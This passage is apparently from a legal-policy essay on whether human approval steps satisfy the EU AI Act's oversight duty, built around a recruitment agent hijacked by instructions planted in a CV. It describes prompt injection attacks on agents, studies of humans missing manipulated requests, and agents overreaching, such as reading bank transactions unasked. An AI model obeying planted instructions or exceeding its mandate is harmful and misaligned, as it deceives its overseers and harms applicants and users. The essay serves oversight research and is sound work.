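The May draft still cites Part 1 of the trustworthiness series under its old title, which included human oversight, and counts some of Part 1's contents among its own requirements. Part 1 is now a draft about logging. JTC 21 will presumably correct this, especially as the Commission's request requires references between standards to be clear and specific.

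### The cybersecurity draft

The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, covers prompt injection more explicitly than its scope suggests. The definitions in CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) include indirect prompt injection, and a note mentions documents as one way to deliver it, so a CV with planted text clearly qualifies. The committee has no authority to decide what Article 15 means, but its definitions make it harder for a provider to argue that the article is unrelated to prompt injection.

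The draft has much less on defending against it. Each of the five threats listed in Article 15(5) gets separate subclauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. Threats to generative AI models, including language models, share a single clause, 10.6, which has no subclauses and is about a page long. A provider might find more help under data poisoning, which the draft defines to include poisoning of data that the model uses while it is running.

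Clause 11 covers testing, with headings on adversarial tests, red-teaming, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. A company that followed it would probably have to test whether the agent obeys instructions planted in applications.

The company might also try to count its recruiter as part of the defence. The drafters define a "control" as a technical or organisational measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack, and an approval step could fit that definition. The definition is looser than Article 15(5), which Nolte and colleagues read as requiring technical solutions. The draft also allows alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies them in its documentation. Either way, the introduction says that the document doesn't replace requirements on human oversight, so the company would still have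 to meet Article 14 separately.

Neither draft seems to cover manipulated requests. Under the cybersecurity draft, a provider tests whether an attacker can fool the agent, and under the human oversight draft, it tests for automation bias. Neither contents list has a heading for testing whether a hijacked agent's request would fool an attentive approver. The software company could list the manipulated request as a risk scenario under 5.2.1, but an assessor may not be able to require this.

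### Guidance that gives no presumption

The draft of ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard on human oversight of AI systems, was open for comment until 16 February 2026. DIN lists it in Germany as *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, is or recently was also a draft, and prEN 18282 adapts its definition of data poisoning from it. Neither ISO/IEC document gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

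Providers can still cite ISO/IEC documents as supporting evidence, but they have to show for themselves how the documents connect to the Act's requirements, according to Adam Leon Smith's *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*. This gives them more work and more freedom. European standards may also incorporate international texts. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the technical work happens at ISO and the European standards add the link to the Act. The Commission is cautious about this. According to its FAQ, it asked for EN 18286 because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, don't match what the Act requires.

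The Spanish agency AESIA has gone furthest in recommending approval steps. It wrote its guide to human oversight as part of Spain's regulatory sandbox, where companies try out compliance under supervision, and intends it to help until the harmonised standards are ready. But the first of the three measures in the draft standard is reviewing actions afterwards, which the guide doesn't particularly recommend for high-risk uses. A company that followed the guide today might have to redesign its oversight, or at least describe it differently, to fit Part 3. AESIA says it will update the guide as the standards develop.

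AESIA also makes the deployer responsible for deciding how much autonomy the system gets and the provider responsible for building the mechanisms for each level. For the recruitment agent, the employer could therefore choose to approve each batch or review it later, and the software company would have to support both.

The guide recommends logging both the action the system proposed and the action the person took, which is useful when they differ. If the recruiter approves the manipulated shortlist unchanged, the two entries will be identical, and nobody reading the log could tell whether the recruiter reviewed the list carefully.

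One of AESIA's two running examples, an insulin pump, shows when approval works. The system proposes a dose, and a doctor checks it against the patient's blood values before the patient receives it. The doctor knows how the two should relate, so a dose that didn't match would stand out. But the system also collects the blood values. If an attacker changed them, the dose would still match and the doctor would probably approve it. The recruiter is in much the same position, except that the recruiter could open the original CVs.

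The Commission's guidelines don't fill the gap yet, because its May drafts cover classification and leave compliance for later. The drafts came more than three months after the 2 February due date, and the consultation on them ran until 23 June (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). According to Arthur Cox, the drafts mention Article 14 only to say that human oversight is a prerequisite for compliance. Guidelines on Article 14 itself wouldn't be binding or give a presumption of conformity, but the Commission could more easily use them than a technical standard to say whether an approval counts when an attacker has shaped the request.

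## What the duty on automation bias requires and how to test it

Article 14(4)(b) requires that overseers be enabled "to remain aware" of automation bias. The capability and effectiveness readings differ on what this requires. The software company could put a warning on the approval screen, train recruiters, or produce evidence that recruiters catch the agent's mistakes. Collecting that evidence might take months, while writing the warning could take an afternoon.

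The word "remain" implies lasting awareness, so a sentence in a manual that the recruiter reads on the first day is probably not enough. Training is partly the employer's job, because Article 26(2) requires employers to assign trained people to oversight. Point (b) doesn't mention results, so any requirement for a measured result has to come from elsewhere in the Act.

### Awareness as a legal duty

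Laux and Ruschemeier expect many providers to give only a notice, which they argue isn't enough. They find it odd that a product safety law uses a psychological term. To their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The term was already in the Commission's 2021 draft, and the legislative history barely explains it. The European Parliament had warned, citing experiments, that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, but the final preamble doesn't mention the experiments. Anyone who applies the term therefore has to rely on psychological research, which is still unsettled on AI.

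Laux and Ruschemeier criticize the division of duties because the bias has causes such as tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, and screen design, most of which the employer controls. They would therefore read Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that the employer must also make overseers aware of the bias to the extent that the employer controls those causes. This reading seems plausible, as they say, but a court could object that legislators would have written such a duty into the Act if they had wanted it.

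They also object to the focus on awareness. Halving a recruiter's workload may reduce the bias without making the recruiter more aware of it, so a literal reading of point (b) leaves out some of the measures most likely to work.

Awareness is also hard to prove because it is an internal state. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that if oversight has to be effective, automation bias could itself be evidence of a breach. But a single decision rarely proves bias. The recruiter who approved the manipulated shortlist may have either trusted the agent too much or checked carefully and been deceived. Re-enacting the process as an experiment afterwards would probably cost too much.

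A court would also need to know what the right decision was. In one of their examples, a provider treats a selection as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's. A system that selects 30 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men fails this rule, because the ratio is 75 per cent. The employer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed ratios. They think the only workable evidence for now is expert testimony, for instance from a psychologist who checks the time stamps on approvals for signs of inattention.

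They propose that the harmonised standards refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, including biases other than this one, so that the duty changes as the research does. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement experimentally could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies will want to require it for every high-risk system. The draft standard on human oversight does have a short subclause on testing for automation bias. A weakness of referring to the latest research is that the studies disagree, so a provider could cite the ones that suit it.

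Bauer is more pessimistic about awareness. Bauer thinks the clinicians who followed wrong AI readings of knee scans show point (b) failing in a way that it "anticipates and cannot prevent". One experiment with 40 clinicians can't establish that no design would have helped, but it is a good reason not to accept a notice as proof.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to full experiments. A checklist might cover whether somebody has made the overseer aware of the tendency to overtrust AI, or whether there is a stop button. Checklists take little effort and suit auditors who already work that way, but an overseer can satisfy every item and still miss every error. It is also unclear where a checklist should end, since one could keep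 adding items about skills or maximum shift lengths. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a provider can always justify it afterwards as the best one possible.

In an experiment, overseers would monitor a system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs and overrode them correctly. This measures what Article 14 is meant to achieve, but it needs people who know how to run such studies. The results may not carry over from hiring to credit scoring, or even from one version of the agent to the next, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the experiment.

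Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for example by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear. This wouldn't work well for the recruitment agent. The notice and the stop button are both there, so the checklist result would be clear and nobody would run the experiment.

The recruitment checklist from Punzi and colleagues largely avoids this problem because its questions ask for evidence. They ask what tests, drills or usability studies demonstrate that overseers can detect anomalies, and what evidence shows that measures against over-reliance work. They also ask about parts of the screen that alert users to information hidden by default, such as a shortened list of candidates, which is where the recruiter's problem lies. But a company could still answer with a study of six sympathetic colleagues, because the checklist sets no minimum standard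 for the evidence.

Judging oversight by its results has some official support. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines effective oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". The EDPS says it isn't interpreting the law, so a court needn't adopt that definition.

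### Hiding known faults in normal work

A provider can avoid several of these difficulties by mixing harmless test requests that contain known faults into an approver's normal work. The tester created the fault, so the right answer is clear, and repeated tests provide far more data than a single bad decision.

EU law already provides for this at airports. Under the aviation security rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, X-ray machines can project fictional images of weapons and other threats into the images of real bags. The screener gets no sign that one is coming. Afterwards, the machine tells the screener about a hit, a miss or an alarm at a bag with no projected threat, and it stores each person's results for at least a year. If an airport uses this for on-the-job training, the library must hold at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles. (These details are from the 2015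 text, which the Commission has since amended.)

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) similarly suggests that EU institutions regularly introduce artificial anomalies in their offices and record how accurately and quickly operators respond, provided this doesn't affect the people whose cases are being decided. The EDPS offers the checklist for self-assessment, not as a formal compliance test.

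For the recruitment agent, the provider could create the faults by attacking a copy of the agent with planted instructions and fictional applicants, then saving the requests it produces. These would be worded as smoothly as real manipulated requests. The software would then add one of the fictional applicants to a real batch, perhaps in third place with a high score and an unremarkable CV. Whatever the recruiter decided, the software would send nothing, remove the fictional applicant, tell the recruiter it was a test, and ask for a decision on the real shortlist.

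The difficulty of the faults matters. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in research papers, ten in each. The first errors were so basic that the models caught nearly all of them. Making useful ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, for example removing the sentence that explained how the main measure was calculated. The recruiter faces a similar problem, because the manipulated request is dangerous mainly for what it leaves out.

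It would also help to test with two kinds of fault. If a recruiter misses faults visible in the request, such as a shortlisted accountant with no accounting qualification, the problem is probably attention, which point (b) covers. If the recruiter catches those but misses faults that only the original applications would reveal, the problem is deception, and the provider has to change what the screen shows.

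### Counting wrong refusals as well

A recruiter who refuses every request would catch every fault but also block every correct action. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that the Act gives providers a reason to encourage excessive refusals, because it mentions over-reliance but not the opposite error, excessive distrust of algorithms. These refusals would harm employers, as well as applicants whom the agent had treated correctly. So the test has to count wrong refusals of honest requests as well as wrong approvals.

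Signal detection theory separates the two things that determine these counts, as *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) explains. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell a bad request from a good one. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the person needs before refusing. If H is the share of faulty requests they refuse, F is the share of honest requests they refuse, and z converts a share into its position on a normal curve, then

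d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

*EduPanel* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a different task. Experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44 per cent of the errors and disagreed with 10 per cent of the correct ratings. This gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, so the experts had some ability to spot errors but leaned towards accepting the ratings. More suspicious experts with the same d′ could have caught 70 per cent of the errors, but they would have disagreed with about 27 per cent of the correct ratings. A warning on the screen might only make reviewers more suspicious in this way, changing c but not d′.

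The experts also often recognised a problem without acting on it. They revised their own ratings in 21 per cent of cases with a planted error, barely more than the 17 per cent of cases without one. The recruiter's test should therefore count refusals and corrections, not later remarks that something looked odd.

### How many correct refusals are enough

Suppose that the true unsafe approval rate is p, so the approver wrongly allows a share p of faulty requests. If the tests are independent, the chance of n correct refusals in a row is

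(1 − p)ⁿ.

An approver who wrongly approves 10 per cent of faulty requests has a 4.7 per cent chance (0.9²⁹) of correctly refusing 29 in a row. So if an approver refuses all 29, the provider can say with 95 per cent confidence that the approver's error rate, p, is below 10 per cent. Showing that p is below 5 per cent takes 59 refusals without a miss, and showing that it is below 1 per cent takes 299. For small values of p, the number needed is roughly 3/p.

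Good approvers will often fail such a test. Someone with a true miss rate of 2 per cent has a 44 per cent chance of missing at least one of 29 requests. The provider could plan a longer test that allows one miss, which takes 46 requests to show a miss rate below 10 per cent and 93 to show one below 5 per cent. It has to choose the plan beforehand. If it ran the 29-request test fifteen times on approvers with a true miss rate of 10 per cent and reported only the best run, it would have a more than 50 per cent chance of reporting no misses.

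The result also applies only to the kind of fault tested. Refusing 29 unqualified accountants does not show that a reviewer would notice the two strong candidates among the 172 rejections.

### Why an expected test flatters the result

Recruiters who know that a test is running this week will read more carefully, so the result will reflect their best effort rather than their usual care. Airport screeners know that the fictional images will appear, but not when. An employer could do the same by telling recruiters that some requests are tests, without saying which.

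Permanent testing may itself keep people alert, and the EDPS lists artificial anomalies as an aid to vigilance. If it does, the measured rate holds only while the tests continue.

A test with many faulty requests is misleading for a similar reason. When faults are common, a slight oddity is good evidence of one, and when they are rare, the same oddity is usually innocent. An ideal approver who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would refuse a share of faulty requests equal to

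Φ(d′/2 − ln[(1 − q)/q] / d′),

where q is the share of requests that are faulty and Φ is the area under the normal curve up to that point. With a d′ of 2, this approver catches 84 per cent of faults when half of the requests are faulty, 46 per cent when one in ten is, and less than 2 per cent when one in 500 is. Real approvers don't calculate like this, and most would consider a harmful approval worse than an unnecessary refusal. But even if they considered it fifty times worse, the catch rate would fall from nearly 100 per cent to 44 per cent between the first case and the last. A demonstration in which half of the requests are attacks therefore tells a regulator very little about normal use.

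Keeping faults rare makes the test slow. If 2 per cent of requests are tests, 29 tests take 1,450 requests, and a recruiter who approves five shortlists a week would need more than five years. The provider could instead pool results from 58 recruiters over five weeks, but the average can hide differences between them. If nine recruiters in ten catch every fault and the tenth catches none, the average miss rate is 10 per cent, and the tenth recruiter's applicants have no protection. Recording results for each recruiter, as airports do for screeners, would help, although the employer would have to explain to its staff what it does with their scores.

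### What an override rate can show

Most companies will want to use a cheaper number that they already have, the share of the agent's proposals that people override. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), which is about measuring how companies use AI, says that researchers have converged on this rate and on the accuracy of overrides as core indicators of well-judged trust. The rate alone is weak evidence. Suppose two approvers each handle 10,000 requests, of which 20 are manipulated:

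| | First approver | Second approver |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated requests refused | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Honest requests refused | 0 of 9,980 | 20 of 9,980 |
| Override rate | 0.2 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

A low rate can mean that the agent is good, that nobody is checking, or that people see problems but can't act on them. *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, an article by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, recounts an EDPS example of the third case. Polish employment advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into categories, but heavy workloads, poor training and pressure from the organisation often kept them from doing so.

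A high intervention rate isn't reassuring either. According to the EDPS's checklist, a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly has a deficient design and shouldn't be used until it is fixed. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends checking the reasons for refusals and the time spent, as well as reviewing individual cases.

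Review time is better at showing that oversight failed than that it worked. A recruiter who approves a shortlist and 172 rejections after 40 seconds can't have read the CVs, but spending half an hour is much weaker evidence that they reviewed them properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

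The accuracy of overrides would be a better measure, but companies often can't calculate it from their logs. *Adoption Telemetry* points out that a company would have to link a person's later action to the agent's earlier output, and that many systems don't record the link. For example, if a recruiter phones a rejected candidate without recording the call, the agent's log still shows an approved rejection. Even with perfect logs, somebody would have to know which approvals were mistakes, and in a successful attack nobody does. Of these measures, only test requests with known faults avoid this problem.

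### Who sets the threshold

The Act doesn't set a minimum catch rate, a maximum unsafe approval rate or an expected override rate, so the provider must set the thresholds that Article 9 requires. Punzi and colleagues would have the provider state which thresholds it chose, why they are appropriate and which alternatives it considered. The airport rules don't give a pass mark for the fictional images either, though they refer to a separate decision for more detailed requirements. *Adoption Telemetry* says it can't yet propose a threshold for overrides.

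A provider could start from the risk it has declared acceptable and calculate the share of successful attacks that approvers must catch. In the earlier example, a company that used GPT-5.6 Sol and accepted one displaced applicant per 10,000 needed approvers to catch at least 87 per cent. It could support that figure with 22 correct refusals in a row, as long as the test requests resembled the real attacks.

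I think point (b) by itself requires more than a notice but doesn't require a particular result. The case for measuring comes from the word "effectively" in Article 14(1) and the testing duty in Article 9. A provider that has measured nothing will find it hard to show that its approval step is effective, but a mediocre result doesn't automatically mean the law has been broken.

Bauer expects that until late 2027, contracts will determine whether human backup is real, if anything does. An employer buying a recruitment agent now could therefore ask the software company for its unsafe approval rate and the share of faulty requests in the test that measured it.

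## How often approvers notice manipulated requests

The capability and effectiveness readings differ on the law, and they also tend to rest on different assumptions about how often approvers notice manipulation. If recruiters who can refuse a shortlist usually caught manipulated ones, most approval steps would pass on either reading. If they almost never did, a provider could pass on the capability reading with an approval screen that protects almost nobody. Researchers have started to measure how often people catch manipulated requests, mostly with online volunteers and programmers, but their definitions of catching an attack vary widely.

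### Hiring with a compromised agent

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, ran the experiment closest to the recruiter's situation. They recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and gave each of them three of nine tasks to complete with an AI agent. In one task, the participant played a hiring manager and chose the best candidate from a set of CVs after hidden instructions had changed the agent's ranking. Other tasks included producing a medical report, planning a trip and answering email.

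Every task contained an attack, and the researchers checked beforehand that the attacks worked. An agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, followed them 98.9 per cent of the time. The results therefore show how people perform after the model has failed, which is when an approver is needed.

After the last task, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Where people had seen only a one-time warning at the start, 8.6 per cent noticed. The lower figure, 2.7 per cent, is the share who could also describe correctly what had gone wrong. (The paper presents these as shares of participants. But it also counts 85 of the 303 people, or 28 per cent, as having perceived an attack, while its overall noticing rate is 14.1 per cent. The rates are therefore probably shares of attacks, with three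 attacks per person.)

A recruiter can refuse a shortlist on a vague suspicion, but needs something closer to a correct explanation to work out that the 172 rejections are also unreliable, or to tell the software company what happened. Article 14(4)(a) mentions "detecting and addressing" anomalies, so both figures are relevant to it.

Neither figure is an approval rate, though. Participants who felt uneasy might still have chosen the candidate the attacker was promoting, and others might have rejected it for their own reasons without noticing anything. Participants also had to remember their doubts until the end. Because every task contained an attack, the study can't show how often people would have called an honest agent's output questionable.

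IT professionals were no better than other participants at noticing attacks. With the one-time warning, they noticed 6.8 per cent and the others 9.6 per cent. When the agent recommended a malicious software package, the professionals noticed none of the attacks and the others 8.1 per cent. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts check the quality of the agent's work but assume the process behind it is sound. The overall gap is small enough to be due to chance. The study still makes it hard to argue that IT experience protects people, but Li and colleagues leave open whether this also applies to experts in medicine, finance or human resources.

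Confidence didn't help either. About three-quarters of the participants were confident beforehand that they could spot problems with AI. The more confident participants noticed 8.0 per cent of the attacks and the less confident ones 8.9 per cent, so an employer can't find good approvers by asking people whether they would be good at approving requests.

Participants who judged the output inconsistent with what they expected noticed the manipulation much more often, at 24.3 per cent against 6.9 per cent. This comparison is partly circular, since finding the output inconsistent is close to noticing something odd, but the result fits the idea that a recruiter should form some expectations before seeing the agent's ranking.

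### Warnings that interrupt

Li and colleagues also compared three kinds of warning. The noticing rate was 8.6 per cent with the one-time notice, 20.0 per cent with a reminder beside each of the agent's replies, and 25.0 per cent with an alert that stopped the work until the person acknowledged it. The rate of correct identification apparently rose from 2.7 per cent with the notice to 17.2 per cent with the alert, though the paper labels these two figures inconsistently.

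Only 24 per cent of participants noticed the one-time notice. A software company that uses such a notice to address automation bias under Article 14(4)(b) would be relying on something most of these participants missed.

The alert worked best when the request was easy to check. The noticing rate rose from 6.3 to 40 per cent for a cover letter and from 9.8 to 50 per cent for a web search, but only from 7.9 to 15 per cent for a travel booking and from 9.3 to 15 per cent for email. On the recruiter's screen, following up an alert about the third-placed applicant would mean checking one CV, while following up an alert about the rejections would mean checking 172.

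These results are less solid than the percentages suggest. The paper gives the sizes of the three groups as 101, 103 and 99 in its description of the design, but as 183, 60 and 60 in its results. If the second set is right, about 20 people did each task with the alert, and 15 per cent of them is three people. Some of the improvement may also come from extra suspicion rather than better judgement, because a warning makes people more likely to say that something was odd, although the rise in correct identification suggests that suspicion doesn't explain all of it.

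Alerts also depend on software that can recognise suspicious outputs. If the software flagged 90 per cent of manipulated outputs, and 25 per cent of the people it alerted noticed the problem, they would catch 22.5 per cent of manipulated outputs (0.9 × 0.25).

Warnings can also backfire. People who saw the stronger warnings and missed the attack often reported trusting the agent more afterwards, and some said the alerts had made them feel safer. An honest notice about prompt injection might similarly reassure the recruiter by suggesting that the software company has thought about the problem.

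Over 90 per cent of those who noticed an attack with either of the stronger warnings said they would be more careful in future. Li and colleagues therefore propose simulated attacks as training. Test requests with known faults could both train approvers and measure their performance. However, what people say they will do is weak evidence of what they will do, and the researchers didn't retest the participants later.

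### Harmful requests in plain view

A test in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that people don't reliably refuse requests, even when the request itself shows the problem. An example of such a request would be an agent asking to email the whole applicant database to a stranger.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study using Claude Code, its agent for programmers. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never have run. The command was refused by 143 testers (13.6 per cent), so the unsafe approval rate was 86.4 per cent.

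Performance also fell as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. This is the most direct evidence here for what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. (People who click quickly also reach fifty requests sooner, which may account for part of the drop.)

The testers had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why an automated check would replace individual approvals as Claude Code's default. The check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison, who writes about AI security, accepts that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that the check let 11 per cent through, and he worries more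 about prompt injection than about accidents.

The overlap between the two sets of refusals matters more for Article 14 than either rate. The automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, or about 5 per cent. Adding the testers' approvals to the check would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent. The commands that the check missed are the kind of remaining risk that Article 14(2) addresses, and the testers caught a smaller share of them than of dangerous commands overall. However, the testers were reviewing every request, and they might have done better if they had seen only the few that the software couldn't settle.

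People who know they are looking for threats do much better. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players of a browser game about approving a coding agent's commands missed about one threat in three. The developer collected 409,000 decisions from over 40,000 runs. Players missed 11.7 per cent of obviously destructive commands but 35.0 per cent of attempts to read files outside the agent's task, such as stored passwords.

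Players most often missed a command with a familiar, innocent-sounding name, approving it 64.7 per cent of the time even though a log just above the request showed what it would really do. They missed the game's three commands of this kind 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 28.4 per cent for other attempts to steal data or run an attacker's code. This is the game's closest result to a manipulated request, and it suggests that showing the evidence on screen isn't enough if people read only the line they have to approve.

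Players also refused many harmless commands, including one that 59 per cent of them blocked. About 35 per cent of players caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. The players were self-selected and short of time, and the developer presents the exercise as a game, not an academic study.

About 34 per cent of the commands in the game were threats, whereas Anthropic's testers each saw one threat in a whole session, which is closer to how often threats appear in ordinary work. This difference probably explains part of the gap between one-third and 86 per cent, although the two groups and their commands also differed in other ways.

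### Approving what the user never asked for

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who don't work in software as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. No attacker prompted the overreach, and each request described the action accurately in plain language.

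One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions automatically and passed the others to the participant. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information), choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
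|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6 per cent | 53.9 per cent | 39.6 per cent |
| Overreach requests approved | 96 of 238 | 142 of 308 | 133 of 199 |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the decisions back to them, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under standing rules. Most of the difference was therefore not due to rules that allowed too much automatically.

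Yan's comparison of the approval rates is exploratory, because people with standing rules saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about. Those who had chosen "never" for an action had already blocked it. This selection can't explain the lower overall protection, because the 39.6 per cent includes the automatic refusals. It isn't clear why people approved more after writing rules.

Participants asked to approve each action could partly tell overreach from necessary actions. They refused 59.6 per cent of the overreach and only about 6 per cent of the necessary actions, a respectable sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. They still approved two in five unrequested actions, though some of these did little harm. Excluding a call to the airport, which 30 of the 34 people in that group approved, they approved 32 per cent of the unrequested actions.

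Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of requests may not solve the problem. The automated review cut the requests from 18 to 10 but left in all seven overreaching actions. People approved 46 per cent of these actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group that saw all 18 requests.

People's stated preferences didn't reliably predict what they approved, either. In 56 cases, someone with standing rules faced an unrequested action of a kind they had earlier told the researcher the assistant should never take. They approved it in 24 of those cases. Participants in all three groups also reported feeling very much in control, so the software company couldn't learn from a customer survey which arrangement protects people.

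Participants spent about two minutes making decisions in the simulated day, with no real money or messages at stake. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment. Without the added participants, the gap was 25.0 points, but the group had only 16 people.

### Watching the agent instead of its request

An approver who follows each step has more chances to see something go wrong. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 22 people on web pages that contained manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes and misleading questions. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites by clicking and typing, on eight others. They supervised it by watching recordings, which they could pause, and skipping any in which they disagreed with what it was doing.

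In Tang and colleagues' table, people who supervised the agent were less likely to fall for the designs in 10 of the 16 tasks and more likely to in 2. There was no change in the other 4, where everybody had already avoided the trick. Tang and colleagues nevertheless write that people did better in 14 tasks. Some improvements were large. For example, avoidance of pre-selected options rose from 33 to 80 per cent.

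This is the most favourable result for human oversight. People mostly achieved it by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, often without recognising the trick. That gives the capability reading some support, because an overseer who can see what the agent is doing may prevent harm without understanding the attack.

Supervision also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66 per cent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 per cent when working alone, and several looked only at the product the agent had picked. A recruiter who looks only at the eight shortlisted applicants would be doing the same, but the participants could watch how the agent made its choice, whereas the recruiter sees only a finished ranking of 180 people. Only about 11 people did each task under supervision, so one person changes a task's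 result by about 9 points.

Giving approvers the original documents may help less than one would hope. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put instructions meant for agents in the fine print of web pages, such as privacy policies. They then asked 39 people to complete tasks on the pages without an agent. The researchers had told them to avoid privacy violations, but 38 accepted a policy that contained planted commands, and 35 of those also entered sensitive information that the task didn't need.

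The agents in the study, which ran on models from 2024 and 2025, fell for the fine print between 18 and 74 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues think that they failed for the opposite reason to people. The agents gave every line of text the same weight, whereas people skipped the parts that looked unimportant. If that's right, an approver and an agent can have the same document open and only the agent will have read the planted instructions. The participants weren't approving anything on an agent's behalf, so their rate can't stand in for an unsafe approval rate. (For some of the other tricks, the paper's text and table also give different figures for people.)

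### Approvals in everyday use

Participants in laboratory studies receive approval requests, but in practice users sometimes let agents act without asking. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports about coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. The user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval (known as "YOLO mode"), and in 31, the request didn't contain enough information for an informed decision. A few reports fall into both groups. Prompt injection played a part in 21 of the 290.

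Nobody reports the incidents they prevented by refusing a request, so these counts can't show how often approval works. They do show two ways an approval step can fail, and a better-written request would fix only one of them. Users also sometimes don't notice the harm. Where the reports indicated whether the user knew about it, 10 per cent had found out late and 8 per cent hadn't noticed at all, typically because an attacker had quietly copied passwords or keys. The employer that rejected two good accountants probably wouldn't have noticed either.

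Claude Code users commonly skip approvals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users let it act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. By June, 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, according to Anthropic's article on its test.

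Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's individual requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 per cent. Most of these requests are presumably harmless. Users object more often to the overall approach, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, though many of those rejections are presumably about taste and not safety.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists turning off all requests as one way users escape approval fatigue. If the instructions tell recruiters to read every request but the evidence shows that people soon stop, clicking without reading is arguably foreseeable misuse under Article 14(2), and the software company, as provider, should allow for it in its oversight measures.

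Experienced users may still be overseeing the agent. In Anthropic's February data, they interrupted it in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users, which the company interprets as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17 per cent). None of the common reasons listed suggests that they were catching attacks. Claude itself categorised the reasons, and the data covers one company's product, used mainly for programming.

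Resilient Cyber quotes Anthropic's researchers as concluding that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, but its own test supports the claim.

### What this does to each view

The capability reading remains a possible interpretation of the law, because no experiment can settle what "enabled" means, but it becomes harder to defend on practical grounds. Its supporters could reply that Article 26(2) requires competent, trained overseers, and that paid volunteers in a simulation are neither. This is a reasonable objection to the studies by Li and colleagues and by Yan. It is less convincing against Anthropic's test, whose participants were professional testers and allowed the largest share of harmful requests.

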